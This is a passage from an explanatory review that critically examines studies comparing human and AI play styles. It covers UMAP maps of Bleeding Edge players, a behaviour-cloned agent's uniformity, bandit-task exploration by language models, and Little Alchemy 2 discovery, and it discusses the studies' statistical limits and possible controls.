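Thirty-six features are too many to plot directly, so the researchers used UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which draws each player as a dot on a map and places players with similar features close together. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) describe the method's two stages.

First, UMAP finds each player's k nearest neighbours, the k other players whose features differ least from theirs. If d(i, j) is the distance between the features of players i and j, the link from i to a neighbour j has the weight

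w(i, j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance from player i to the nearest other player, so the link to that player has a weight of 1. UMAP sets σᵢ so that the weights of i's links add up to log₂ k, which is 4 when k is 16. The weight from i to j can differ from the weight from j to i, so UMAP combines the two by adding them and subtracting their product. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6.

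In the second stage, UMAP places each player as a dot on a flat map, then moves the dots in small steps. These steps pull linked players together, more strongly if their link has a high weight, and push randomly chosen players apart. The final map varies somewhat from run to run because UMAP relies on random choices.

### What distances on the map mean

Two neighbouring dots on a UMAP map probably represent players with similar features, though the map places some dissimilar players together. Larger distances are a much less reliable guide to similarity. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review co-written by one of UMAP's inventors, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) warn that the distance between two clusters on such a map does not indicate how different the clusters are in the original data.

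The axes have no meaning either, since rotating the whole UMAP map would not change which players are neighbours. Researchers often overlook this, and *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found published maps with axes labelled "UMAP1" and "UMAP2", as if each axis measured something.

UMAP's most important limitation for comparing people with AI agents is that the size of a cloud of dots does not show how varied the players are. Suppose three invented players have fight-flight ratios of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80, and three others have ratios of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.36. The differences within the second trio are a tenth of those within the first, but ρᵢ and σᵢ are also a tenth as large, so the formula gives exactly the same weights. The same holds for groups of any size. If UMAP maps two groups separately, a group whose members are ten times more alike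 can fill just as much of the page. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists the loss of density differences among the known shortcomings of UMAP and related methods.

Some distortion is unavoidable in any flat map. On a page, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a space of 36 features, 37 points can. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured this distortion on maps in which each dot is a cell and the features describe the activity of its genes. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original data. The average Jaccard distance, the share of the combined neighbours that appear in only one of the two sets, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, a cell keeps about 14 of its 30 original neighbours.

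Chari and Pachter also picked groups of cells that were close to one another in the original data, and groups whose cells were far apart. Both kinds of group looked equally scattered on the map. They concluded that such maps do more harm than good when exploring biological data.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) accept that the maps do not preserve distances, but argue that Chari and Pachter used inadequate measures of quality. Using measures of how well a map preserves neighbourhoods and known classes of cell, they find that the maps can still provide useful biological information. So the dispute is mainly about how useful the maps are for finding groups, and neither side defends reading distances from them.

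The figures for cells don't carry over directly to Bleeding Edge, which has far fewer features to compress. But it has only 123 players, and McInnes and colleagues advise care with fewer than 500 data points. They also warn that UMAP can find structure in noise, so a cluster or a curved line of dots could be due to chance.

The units of the features can also change the map. Two players might differ by 0.12 in an area feature and by two timesteps in a time-of-maximum feature. Euclidean distance adds up squared differences, so the area contributes 0.12² = 0.0144 and the time contributes 2² = 4. Unless the researchers rescale the features, the times could almost entirely determine which players appear close together. De Bodt and colleagues recommend that researchers report their settings and try more than one mapping method. Sharma and colleagues report neither their UMAP settings nor any rescaling.

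### Reading the colours

The axes of a UMAP map don't show which features separate the players, but colouring the dots by individual features can help, as De Bodt and colleagues recommend. Sharma and colleagues coloured their human map first by score and then by the ratio of fight area to flight area. They report that the ratio, not the score, shaped the map.

This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the area ratio was one of the 36 features that UMAP used to arrange the players, and the score was not. UMAP places players with similar features close together, so some pattern in the ratio is to be expected. A clear pattern was not guaranteed, because the ratio would have had little influence on the arrangement if all the other features had varied independently of it. The pattern therefore suggests that the ratio varies together with many of the other fight-flight features, but it is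 not independent evidence that fight-flight matters more than score.

De Bodt and colleagues recommend using such maps only to suggest hypotheses, and testing them separately. The most direct test for fight-flight is to compare the area ratios of people and AI agents without a map, using their means, their variances and the earth mover's distance between them.

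## Bleeding Edge: how the humans and the AI agent differed, and what the study can show

Sharma and colleagues built their agent by *behaviour cloning*, which trains a program to predict the actions that people took in recorded play. The agent's only input is 128 video frames of the screen, each shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. It outputs a probability for each of the twelve buttons and for each of eleven positions along each axis of the two joysticks. It received no reward during training, so it could learn to win only by copying people who were trying to win.

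The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 222 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training data came from 57,661 recordings, each of one person playing one game, totaling 7,907 hours. To save time and memory, the researchers stopped training before the agent had gone through all the data once. It isn't clear how much of the data they used. They report 72,000 training steps with 12 sequences of 128 frames per step, which comes to about 111 million frames, or 6% of the total. But if each of the 16 processors handled its own 12 sequences, training covered roughly the whole set.

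To observe the agent, the researchers picked random situations from recorded games, kept those with the characters they wanted, and let the agent take over for one minute. They made 600 of these *rollouts*. The published results cover 534 of them: 116 as Daemon (a damage character), 210 as ZeroCool (a support), and 208 as Makutu (a tank). The agent draws each action at random from the probabilities it predicts. No two rollouts are quite alike, so the researchers counted each one as a separate "AI player".

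### What the comparison found

The 123 people who played Daemon varied in how readily they fought, and their map was organised by the ratio of fight to flight. Almost all of the 116 AI players fled, and the AI players very rarely dealt damage after an opportunity. Sharma and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other characters.

In explore-exploit, people mostly headed for the nearest power cells or platform, though some did so more than others. The agent was almost equally likely to move towards or away from the target. The ratio of explore to exploit organised the human map but not the agent's. Score didn't organise the human or the agent's map in either fight-flight or explore-exploit.

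The agent also spent much more of its time alone:

| Character | People: solo play | Agent: solo play |
|---|---|---|
| Daemon | 44.3% | 73.7% |
| ZeroCool | 31.2% | 70.0% |
| Makutu | 34.6% | 70.4% |

Sharma and colleagues describe these figures as shares of playing time, but they seem to calculate them as completions of the solo and group task-sets relative to opportunities. Human solo play ranged from 31% to 44% across the nine characters for which the paper reports it, so the agent's 70% or more is well outside the ordinary differences between characters.

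Of these comparisons, only solo play has published numbers for both groups. For fight-flight and explore-exploit, the paper gives curves and coloured maps, but no variances and no distances between the human and AI distributions.

### One agent counted as 116 players

All 116 AI players are the same network following the same policy, so they resemble group Y in the opening example, whose members all fight half the time. The 123 people each have their own policy and could resemble group X. The comparison is like one between 123 people and 116 separate minutes from one person's games. Those minutes would differ through luck and circumstance, but all of that variation would be within one player.

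A single network could still reproduce a range of styles, in the way that a language model can continue a text in the style of its author. A perfect clone would choose its actions with the probability

π_clone(a | h) = Σᵢ P(i | h) × πᵢ(a | h)

Here h is the game history available to the clone, πᵢ is the policy of player i, and P(i | h) is the probability that a recording that looks like h came from player i. If h identifies a particular player, the clone acts like that player. Otherwise it acts like a blend of all the players.

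Suppose a clone is trained on group X, in which half the players always fight and half never do. If its input is only the current encounter, nothing identifies which kind of player it is copying, so it learns to fight half the time and its rollouts look like group Y. If its input also includes the previous encounter, it learns to repeat what the player did last time. Each rollout then has an equal chance of starting with a fight or a retreat, and every later encounter repeats that choice. Half the rollouts contain only fights and half only retreats, so a single network can reproduce group X.

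The result therefore depends on how much of the past the agent can see. The recordings contain 1.7 billion frames in 7,907 hours, or about 60 a second, so a window of 128 consecutive frames covers about two seconds. If the researchers kept only every sixth frame, the window would cover about 13 seconds. Neither window is likely to show how a player dealt with several earlier enemies, so the agent had little opportunity to recognise that a player was bold and keep playing that way.

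The rollouts all came from one policy, but that does not fully explain why they looked so alike. Each AI player's features came from one minute of play, while each person's came from about five games, or some 43 minutes if those games were as long as the average training recording. With so much less play per AI player, chance should have made the AI players' features vary more than the people's.

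The AI players' fight-flight ratios probably varied little because the agent hardly ever fought. If each rollout contained 20 opportunities to fight and the agent took 2% of them, the probability of a rollout with no fights would be 0.98²⁰ = 0.67. Two-thirds of the AI players would then have a fight-flight ratio of zero, so the low average and the lack of variety would not be separate findings.

"Uniformity" is also a doubtful description of the explore-exploit result. Sharma and colleagues say that their AI players varied somewhat in how much they explored and exploited, but that players who explored more had no other distinctive features. Chance would produce this pattern. A person who habitually heads straight for targets will tend to do so with both power cells and platforms, so these features are linked. If chance decides how often a rollout moves towards each kind of target, one feature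 does not predict the others, and the high and low ratios are scattered across the map.

### Timid or aimless

Dealing damage takes more skill than moving away. A player has to get within range, face the enemy and press the right button in time, whereas any step away from a nearby enemy completes the flight task-set. On open ground, an agent that wandered at random would move away from the nearest enemy about half the time. If it never landed a blow, it would look timid even though it was ignoring enemies.

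An agent wandering aimlessly would also move towards the nearest power cells about as often as away from them, and the measured probabilities were almost equal. The researchers describe this as a balance of exploring and exploiting, but an agent can move away from a target without looking for anything else. An aimless agent would also rarely find its way back to its teammates. A general weakness at pursuing goals could therefore produce the results on all three measures.

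A later Microsoft agent shows that such a weakness is plausible. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with 103 million parameters to imitate human players, using about one pass over 9,875 hours of Bleeding Edge. They tested it on a simple part of the Skygarden map, where players start on a small island and use one of three jumppads to launch themselves onto the main island. A good player needs about ten seconds. The agent reached a jumppad in only 56% of 1,000 attempts, though an agent that pressed buttons at random never did.

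Jelley and colleagues attribute the failures to *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those in the test. Their agent was trained on all 13 characters but played only one in the test. It also began each attempt with no earlier frames as input, whereas most training examples included some previous play. Their results show that a clone trained on thousands of hours of this game could still fail at something most players do without thinking. The results can't show why Sharma and colleagues' agent rarely fought, because that agent used a different network.

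### Teammates and enemies that do not react

During the rollouts, each of the other seven characters spent the whole minute repeating the last action its human player had taken before the agent took over. For example, a teammate who had been running forward kept running forward. These characters lost health when the agent hit them, but they did not defend themselves, give chase or come to help.

This makes it harder to regroup, since a player and a teammate must move at least 1,400 units closer together. Suppose characters move 140 units per timestep. Two teammates who run towards each other close that distance in 1,400 / 280 = 5 timesteps. If one stands still, it takes 10. If one runs away in a straight line and the other chases at the same speed, they never meet. In a real game, teammates look for one another, so a teammate may soon reach a person who does nothing to regroup.

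Some of the gap between 44% and 74% for Daemon probably comes from the way the researchers ran the rollouts, since characters that ignore one another seem more likely to drift apart over a minute than to gather. The distortion could also work the other way, because a teammate who happened to stop next to the agent would stay there.

The starting points may add to it. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (Stevenson, Bignell and colleagues, 2026) shows that recorded human play on Skygarden is heavily concentrated around the points where players enter the game and the corridors leading away from them. Random moments from such recordings will often fall in these areas. A person soon moves on, but an agent that can't find a jumppad may spend its whole minute on the launch island while the other characters are elsewhere.

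Unresponsive enemies affect fight-flight too. Two of the four pairs of task-sets apply only when the player has just taken damage. An enemy who repeats one action will not keep hitting a player who moves out of the way, so those two pairs may have had very few opportunities to apply. An enemy who runs past does not turn round, which cuts encounters short. But an enemy who stands still is an easy target, so the conditions did not make every fight harder.

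Sharma and colleagues found that people fought more often when teammates were near, whatever type of character they played. An agent that spends most of its time alone would therefore fight less than people, even if it responded to nearby teammates exactly as people do.

### Whether style is independent of score

The evidence that style is unrelated to score is also thin. Sharma and colleagues saw no pattern when the dots on the maps were coloured by score, but a weak relationship is hard to see that way.

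Correlating the players' scores with their fight-flight ratios would be a better test, but with only 123 players it could not rule out a modest link. Even if the measured correlation were zero, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.18 to 0.18.

The AI map is even less informative about score. Players score in the deposit phase, so a one-minute rollout that falls in the collection phase may offer no way to score. If many rollouts end with the same score, colouring them by score can't reveal a pattern.

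The study also does not compare the agent's scores with people's. It shows that the two groups played differently under these conditions, but not that they did so with equal results. An agent that loses nearly every game would likely play differently from the people who beat it.

### Is fight-flight a stable trait?

The contrast between varied people and uniform agents assumes that a person's fight-flight ratio is a lasting characteristic and not just the luck of a few games. The study contains one small test of this. Twenty-three people had played at least three games each as both Daemon and ZeroCool, and the researchers labelled each person as more inclined to fight or to flee with each character:

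| | Fled as ZeroCool | Fought as ZeroCool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fled as Daemon | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Fought as Daemon | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 10 | 23 |

Twelve people kept their label and eleven changed it. To judge whether twelve is a lot, we need to know how many would keep their label if the two labels were unrelated. In that case, a fraction 13/23 of the 16 people who fled as Daemon would also flee as ZeroCool, and 10/23 of the 7 who fought as Daemon would also fight:

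16 × 13/23 + 7 × 10/23 = 9.04 + 3.04 ≈ 12.1

Chance alone predicts 12.1 agreements, and there were 12. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (12 − 12.1) / (23 − 12.1), or about −0.01.

Sharma and colleagues summarise the table by saying that most people who fled as Daemon also fled as ZeroCool, while most who fought as Daemon switched to fleeing. The proportions who fled as ZeroCool were almost the same in both groups, at 9 out of 16 (56%) and 4 out of 7 (57%), so a person's label with one character did not help to predict their label with the other.

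This does not prove that the trait is absent. With 23 people, a rough 95% interval for κ runs from −0.44 to 0.42, so moderate stability is still possible. A yes-or-no label also discards information, so a tiny change can flip the label of a player near the dividing line. ZeroCool is a healer, so a person who attacks boldly as Daemon may have good reason to hang back as ZeroCool.

The test rules out treating the variation on the Daemon map as established differences in personality. The researchers could check whether people's ratios are at least stable within that map by splitting each person's Daemon games into two halves and correlating the ratios. A low correlation would mean that much of the variation between the 123 people came from luck, opponents or teammates.

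### The same people in two other games

*Change is Hard* (Chen, Bisberg and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, followed 4,830 people from one game to another. Each had played at least 50 ranked games of both League of Legends and Teamfight Tactics. In League of Legends, players each choose a character before two teams of five fight each other. In Teamfight Tactics, eight players each assemble a small army from units that the game offers partly at random, and the armies then fight automatically.

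The researchers measured *flexibility*, or how widely a player spreads their games over the available styles of play. If Pᵢ is the share of games in which a player uses style i, P_max is the share for their favourite style, and k is the number of styles, flexibility is

F = 1 − (1/k) × Σ |P_max − Pᵢ|

League of Legends has 21 styles, based on character types. In Teamfight Tactics, a style is a combination of unit types in the final army.

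The formula is simpler than it looks. No share exceeds P_max and the shares add up to 1, so the sum equals k × P_max − 1, and

F = 1 − P_max + 1/k

Flexibility therefore depends only on how often a player uses their favourite style, regardless of how many others they use. In League of Legends, a player who uses one style 60% of the time and a second 40% scores about 0.45, the same as a player who uses one style 60% of the time and spreads the rest over all twenty others.

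More flexible players won slightly less often in League of Legends but slightly more often in Teamfight Tactics. Yet people who were flexible in one game tended to be flexible in the other. In the model that best predicted flexibility in League of Legends, flexibility in Teamfight Tactics was the second most useful feature. For predicting flexibility in Teamfight Tactics, flexibility in League of Legends ranked fourth, while a player's win rate in Teamfight Tactics ranked only eleventh.

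Chen and colleagues conclude that players' dispositions persist despite the games' incentives. However, those incentives were small. Going by the regression coefficients, a player whose flexibility was 0.1 higher would have a win rate about 0.09 percentage points lower in League of Legends and about 0.35 points higher in Teamfight Tactics. Few players would notice such a difference, so it isn't surprising that they didn't change their habits in response.

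The link between the two games may also be weak. A feature can rank high without being very useful, because the ranking only compares it with other features. The best model accounted for 22% of the variation in League of Legends flexibility, and a simple linear model for only 2%. If the linear model included flexibility in the other game, as the list of features suggests, the straight-line correlation between the two scores can hardly have exceeded √0.02, or about 0.14. The models did better for Teamfight Tactics, where the best one accounted for 46% of the variation, but the most useful feature there was how many games people played per day.

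The sample was also far from typical, since more than half of the people in it came from the top three ranks, which hold less than 1% of all players. So the study gives some evidence that dedicated players carry a habit from one game to another, but it doesn't show that aggression in combat is such a habit.

### Later agents in the same game

Sharma and colleagues call their agent a proof of concept and say their paper is mainly about the evaluation method. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that a better agent might have fought more or stayed with its team. They also suggest that cloning alone may not produce human-like behaviour and that further training may be necessary. But their abstract says that "AI players tend towards uniformity", and results from one briefly trained agent can't support a claim about AI players in general.

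The agent that Jelley and colleagues tested on the jumppads was less uniform. In its successful runs, it used all three jumppads in proportions similar to people's, favouring the middle one. A single clone can therefore reproduce the range of choices that a population makes, at least for one decision. Because the match is in pooled behaviour, it doesn't show that the agent has consistent preferences like an individual player's.

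Further training had mixed effects on variety. The researchers trained the agent again on 300 successful runs selected from its original data, 100 for each jumppad. It then reached a jumppad 89% of the time and used the three more evenly. But its behaviour from some starting points had become narrower, and only 1% of the successful runs to the right-hand jumppad began at the starting points on the right. In the last stage of training, the researchers deliberately removed the variety by rewarding the agent for reaching one chosen jumppad until it did so reliably.

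Microsoft's researchers next built the World and Human Action Model, also called Muse, described in *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*). It can continue a short clip of Bleeding Edge by predicting the images on the screen, the player's button presses, or both. The model is for game designers who want to see how a scene might develop. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Muse*, a version with 1.6 billion parameters learned from more than a billion images and actions, or over seven years of continuous play.

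The researchers judged the model on diversity, consistency with the game's rules, and the ability to keep changes that a user makes to a scene. They define diversity as the ability to generate a wide range of continuations from the same starting clip. For example, from one second of real play, the model generated versions in which the character loitered near the starting point or took different routes to the middle jumppad. They measured diversity by comparing the generated sequences with recordings of human play, using the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance.

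This improves on judging coloured maps by eye because it gives a number and uses human variety as the standard. But it compares collections of sequences, not players, and pooled data can't distinguish group X from group Y. A model could match the variety of human play in this sense without producing a consistently bold or cautious player.

The next version generates up to 17 frames a second, fast enough for a person to play inside the model. Stevenson and colleagues measured its variety by *coverage*, the share of real video clips that have at least one generated clip close to them. They compared two copies of the model, each trained on 28 hours of play, one using random stretches and the other using stretches chosen to start at 1,000 points spread evenly over the map. After 900 frames, or 90 seconds, coverage was 56% for the first copy and 61% for the second. The choice of recordings affects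 how varied a model's output is, but coverage describes what appears on the screen, not how any player behaves.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Sharma and colleagues could run a useful control with data they already have. Every rollout starts at a moment in a recorded game, so the recording also contains what the person did in the next minute. Comparing each rollout with that minute would match people and the agent on character, starting situation and amount of play. The recordings could also show how much one person's play varies. If 116 separate minutes from one person were as much alike as the 116 rollouts, the agent's uniformity would not be evidence of a difference between people and AI.

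To measure the effect of the unresponsive characters, people could play from the same starting points under the same conditions, with everyone else repeating one action. If people playing Daemon then spent a share s of their time alone, the original gap would divide into two parts:

73.7 − 44.3 = (73.7 − s) + (s − 44.3)

The part in the first brackets is the difference between the agent and people under equal conditions, and the rest comes from the conditions. If s were 65%, the conditions would explain 20.7 of the 29.4 percentage points, and the agent's behaviour would explain the other 8.7.

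Controller data could help to show whether the agent avoids fights or fights badly. Its button presses record attempted attacks, including misses, so a high rate of attempts with little damage would point to poor skill. To test whether the agent flees, the researchers could, for instance, compare how often it moves away from an enemy with how often it moves away from a randomly chosen spot at the same distance. If the two rates are the same, it isn't responding to the enemy.

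A fair test of variety between AI players needs more than one agent. Sharma and colleagues suggest grouping the recordings by style of play and training a separate agent on each group. Researchers could go further and copy individual players. *UBCL* (2025), a paper on controllable game-playing agents, lists several earlier projects that did this, including one that used the copies to balance a role-playing game. Forty-three minutes of play is little to learn from, so it might work better to train one agent on everybody and then adjust a copy to each person, as researchers have done in chess. If the copies differed in fight-flight as much as the people they imitate, the original agent's uniformity came from training a single agent on everyone's games.

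It would also help to train the general agent several times from different random starting points, to see how much agents differ by chance. To compare play at equal scores, the researchers would need to have all of these agents play full games against opponents who respond, then compare people and agents whose scores fall in the same range.

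## Choosing between uncertain rewards: similar earnings, different exploration

In Bleeding Edge, walking away from the nearest power cells counted as exploring, whatever the player's reason. Psychologists study exploration with a simpler game that involves no movement, called a *bandit task* after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Each choice earns points and gives the player information about only that option. A player who always chooses the option with the best rewards so far may never find a better one, but testing the others means giving up points.

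*Regret* measures how much a player loses compared with someone who always chooses the best option. If μ* is the average payout of the best option and μₜ the average payout of the option chosen in round t, regret over T rounds is

Regret = (μ* − μ₁) + (μ* − μ₂) + … + (μ* − μ_T)

Suppose one machine gives 7 points on average and another gives 5. A player who chooses the worse machine in three rounds out of ten has a regret of 3 × 2 = 6. This score would be the same whether those were the first three rounds or the last three.

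### Two ways to explore

*Directed exploration* means choosing an option because it is less familiar. *Random exploration* means choosing less consistently when the values are uncertain, without favouring the unfamiliar option. Gershman (2017), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, showed that researchers can distinguish the two by how uncertainty affects choices. His model for two options, A and B, is

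P(choose A) = Φ(w₁ × V + w₂ × RU + w₃ × V/TU)

The symbols have these meanings:

- V = Q_A − Q_B, where Q_A and Q_B are the player's current estimates of what each option pays.
- RU = σ_A − σ_B is the *relative uncertainty*, where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the player's beliefs about A and B.
- TU = √(σ_A² + σ_B²) is the *total uncertainty*.
- Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.
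- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that describe the player. The first is for estimated value, the second for directed exploration and the third for random exploration.

The second and third terms come from two standard computer strategies. An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) program gives each option a bonus proportional to its uncertainty. If the bonus is b points per unit of uncertainty, A's advantage becomes V + b × RU, so b corresponds to w₂/w₁. A *Thompson sampling* program draws one plausible value for each option from its beliefs and picks the option with the higher value. The difference between the two draws has a mean of V and a standard deviation of TU, so it picks A with probability Φ(V/TU). *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* describes Gershman's formula as the simplest hybrid of the two strategies.

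Suppose a player estimates A at 5 points and B at 6, with uncertainties of 3 and 1. Then V = −1, RU = 2 and TU = √(9 + 1) = 3.16. A player with weights (0.4, 0.5, 0) explores only in the directed way:

Φ(0.4 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2) = Φ(0.6) ≈ 0.73

A player with weights (0.4, 0, 0.5) explores only at random:

Φ(0.4 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1/3.16)) = Φ(−0.56) ≈ 0.29

The first player usually picks A, the less familiar option, although it looks worse. If both uncertainties double, to 6 and 2, the probability of choosing A rises to 0.95 for the first player and to 0.32 for the second. More uncertainty can bring the second player's probability of choosing the worse-looking option closer to 0.5, but never above it.

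### From choices to weights

Researchers can see players' choices and payouts but not their beliefs, so they have to assume how players learn. The usual assumption is a *Kalman filter*, which moves the player's estimate for a machine part of the way towards each new payout. The fraction it moves, called the gain, is σ² / (σ² + s²), where σ is the player's uncertainty about the machine and s² is the variance of the machine's payouts around its average. Suppose a player starts with an estimate of 0 and an uncertainty of 10 for each machine, and s² is 10. If the first machine pays 11 points, the gain is 100/110 = 0.91 and the estimate becomes 10. The variance of the belief shrinks by the same fraction, from 100 to 9.1, so the uncertainty falls to 3.0. The other machine still has an estimate of 0 and an uncertainty of 10.

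Repeating this for every round gives V, RU and TU before each choice. The researcher then looks for the weights that make the player's actual choices most probable. Fitting each player separately gives three weights that can be used as features of that player. Many researchers instead fit all players together and assume that individual weights follow a normal distribution around a group mean. The standard deviation of that distribution estimates how much the weights vary between players. This method pulls unusual players' estimated weights towards the group mean, especially when those players made few choices.

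### Ten rounds with two machines

In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave two bandit tasks to language models and compared the models with people in existing datasets. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. They gave each model its past choices and payouts as text and told it that it was a real human trying to earn as many points as possible.

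The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned before choosing. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 either to answer at once or to write out their reasoning first. They changed the setting that controls built-in reasoning for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but DeepSeek-R1 had no such setting.

The first task has two machines with fixed average payouts and lasts ten rounds. Gershman's 45 participants, recruited online, each played it 20 times with new machines each time, and each model played 300 games per setting. The table gives the regret and the fitted weight on relative uncertainty. Its last column gives each group's chance of trying the other machine next in the situation above, after a first payout of 11 points, calculated from the group's average weights.

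| Player | Regret | w₂ | Tries the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.3 | 0.14 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, answering at once | 11.0 | −0.04 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | 15.7 | 0.15 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3, answering at once | 10.9 | −0.01 | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 16.6 | 0.21 | 79% |
| o3-mini, less reasoning | 11.9 | 0.07 | 25% |
| o3-mini, more reasoning | 14.1 | 0.38 | 81% |

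When Gemini 2.0 Flash answered at once, it had almost the same regret as people but showed no sign of directed exploration. When it thought out loud, its directed exploration (w₂) almost exactly matched the human average, but its regret moved further from that of people. Judged by regret alone, the version that answered at once would wrongly appear more human-like.

More reasoning raised w₂ in all five models whose reasoning the researchers could vary, but it didn't reliably improve earnings in this task. Regret rose in the three models in the table, fell from 19.7 to 15.7 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and changed little in GPT-4o-mini.

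In so short a game, exploring can lower a player's expected score. The task draws each machine's average payout from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. After a first payout of 11, a player who tries the other machine loses about 10 points in expectation. The other machine is better only about 17% of the time, and being able to switch to it adds at most 0.94 points per round, or 7.5 points over the eight remaining rounds. Since this gain is smaller than the loss, a player who knew how the task worked would stay with the first machine.

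The differences in regret are also small in practice. Two averages drawn this way differ by 11.3 points on average, so Zhang and colleagues rightly describe the gaps between players as roughly the number of points lost by one wrong choice.

### When the payouts drift

The second task has four options and lasts 300 rounds. The options' average payouts start at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points and change every round. Each average moves 1.64% of the way towards 50 and also shifts by a small random amount, so an option that was poor 100 rounds ago may now be the best. The human data come from 31 men, mostly university students, who played after taking a placebo in a drug experiment. Each model played 15 games per setting.

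Gershman's formula covers only two options, and part of its logic does not extend to more. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out that Thompson sampling reliably favours the option with the higher estimate only when there are two. Suppose two familiar options have almost equal estimates, and a third has a slightly lower estimate but is very uncertain. The third will have the highest draw nearly half the time, and the familiar two will split the rest, so the option with the lowest estimate is the most likely to be chosen.

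For four options, Zhang and colleagues therefore used a different formula:

P(choose k) = exp(β × U_k) / Σ exp(β × Uⱼ), where U_k = Q_k + φ × σ_k + ρ × R_k

The sum runs over all four options j, and R_k is 1 if the player chose option k in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A lower β means more random choices. The other two weights are bonuses in points, φ for each unit of uncertainty and ρ for repeating the last choice.

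| Player | Regret | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,509 | 0.88 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | 1,504 | −2.76 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,532 | −2.46 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, more reasoning | 1,551 | −2.93 | −2.1 |
| UCB program | 2,308 | −9.98 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, answering at once | 3,686 | −6.06 | 10.9 |

In this task, reasoning did lower regret in every model whose reasoning the researchers could vary, cutting Gemini 2.0 Flash's by more than half. Three models' regret came within 50 points of people's, although with so few games the study could have missed a real gap of 400 points. Despite the similar regret, the fitted exploration parameter φ was positive for people and negative for all three models. People were also much more inclined to repeat their last choice.

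A player can have a negative φ without avoiding unfamiliar options. The UCB program's rule gives such options a bonus, yet its φ is the most negative in the table. A likely reason is that the program treats payouts as fixed, while the formula assumes a player who knows that they drift. For such a player, uncertainty about a neglected option keeps growing. A program that settles on one option after sampling the others enough by its own rule will therefore look as if it were avoiding uncertainty. Language models may get negative weights for the same reason, especially as the prompt included no warning that averages would drift.

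There are other reasons to interpret φ cautiously. Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to an *ε-greedy* program, which picks the option with the best average so far, except in a fixed share of rounds when it picks at random. The program ignores uncertainty, yet in a 300-round version of the two-machine task, its φ was −4.5 with 10% random choices and 27 with 90%. Because φ is inside the brackets that β multiplies, a tiny β can make φ very large. The human figure also depends on the version of the formula used. Without the bonus for repeating, φ falls from 0.88 to 0.16, about one standard deviation from zero.

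A simpler measure also suggests that people and models played differently. The *exploitation rate* is the share of rounds in which a player picks the option with the best average payout so far. Over the whole game, it was 77% for people and between 81% and 84% for the three models with similar regret. The human rate stayed fairly steady, while the models' rates swung widely and typically peaked around round 50. The UCB program's rate also peaked early, which fits the idea that it and the models commit to an option before detecting the drift. This measure doesn't depend on fitted weights, but it doesn't show whether players made their other choices to explore or out of carelessness.

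### Exploring by combining elements

One reason to explore is that a discovery can make further discoveries possible, but bandit tasks leave this out. In the video game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to create new ones. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (1.3%) work. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared five language models with records of 29,493 human players.

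The number of elements discovered serves as the score. Within 500 attempts, the averages were:

| Player | Elements discovered |
|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 177 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 9 |

Pan and colleagues then estimated how strongly two properties of an element affected whether a player chose it. The first is uncertainty, which is high for elements the player has rarely used:

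U = √(log T / (n + 1))

T is the number of attempts and n is how many times the player has chosen the element. With T = 100 and natural logarithms, U is 2.15 for an unused element and 0.68 for one used nine times.

The second property is *empowerment*, or how much an element opens up further combinations. For example, the element "human" leads to 83 others, and "alien" to only one. A player can't know these numbers in advance but can guess that humans will combine with more things. The researchers took their estimates from a neural network trained in an earlier study. The estimate for a combination of two elements is the probability that the combination works, multiplied by the average empowerment of what it might produce.

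Most of the models had empowerment weights near zero, well below people's. Only o1 had a higher empowerment weight than people, and its uncertainty weight was also the highest of all. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is, increased the weight on uncertainty but had no detectable effect on empowerment. At higher temperatures, the larger models repeated fewer old combinations, but most of the new ones they tried produced nothing.

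These weights are related to the score. After each attempt, the researchers raised the empowerment values of the two elements if the combination had produced something new, and lowered them slightly if it had failed. A player who simply reuses whatever worked last will therefore seem to prefer empowering elements, and a player who succeeds often will have more such elements to reuse. Part of o1's high weight may therefore result from its success rather than cause it. o1 may also have recalled some of the game's recipes, which are easy to find online, and this would make it appear to have foresight.

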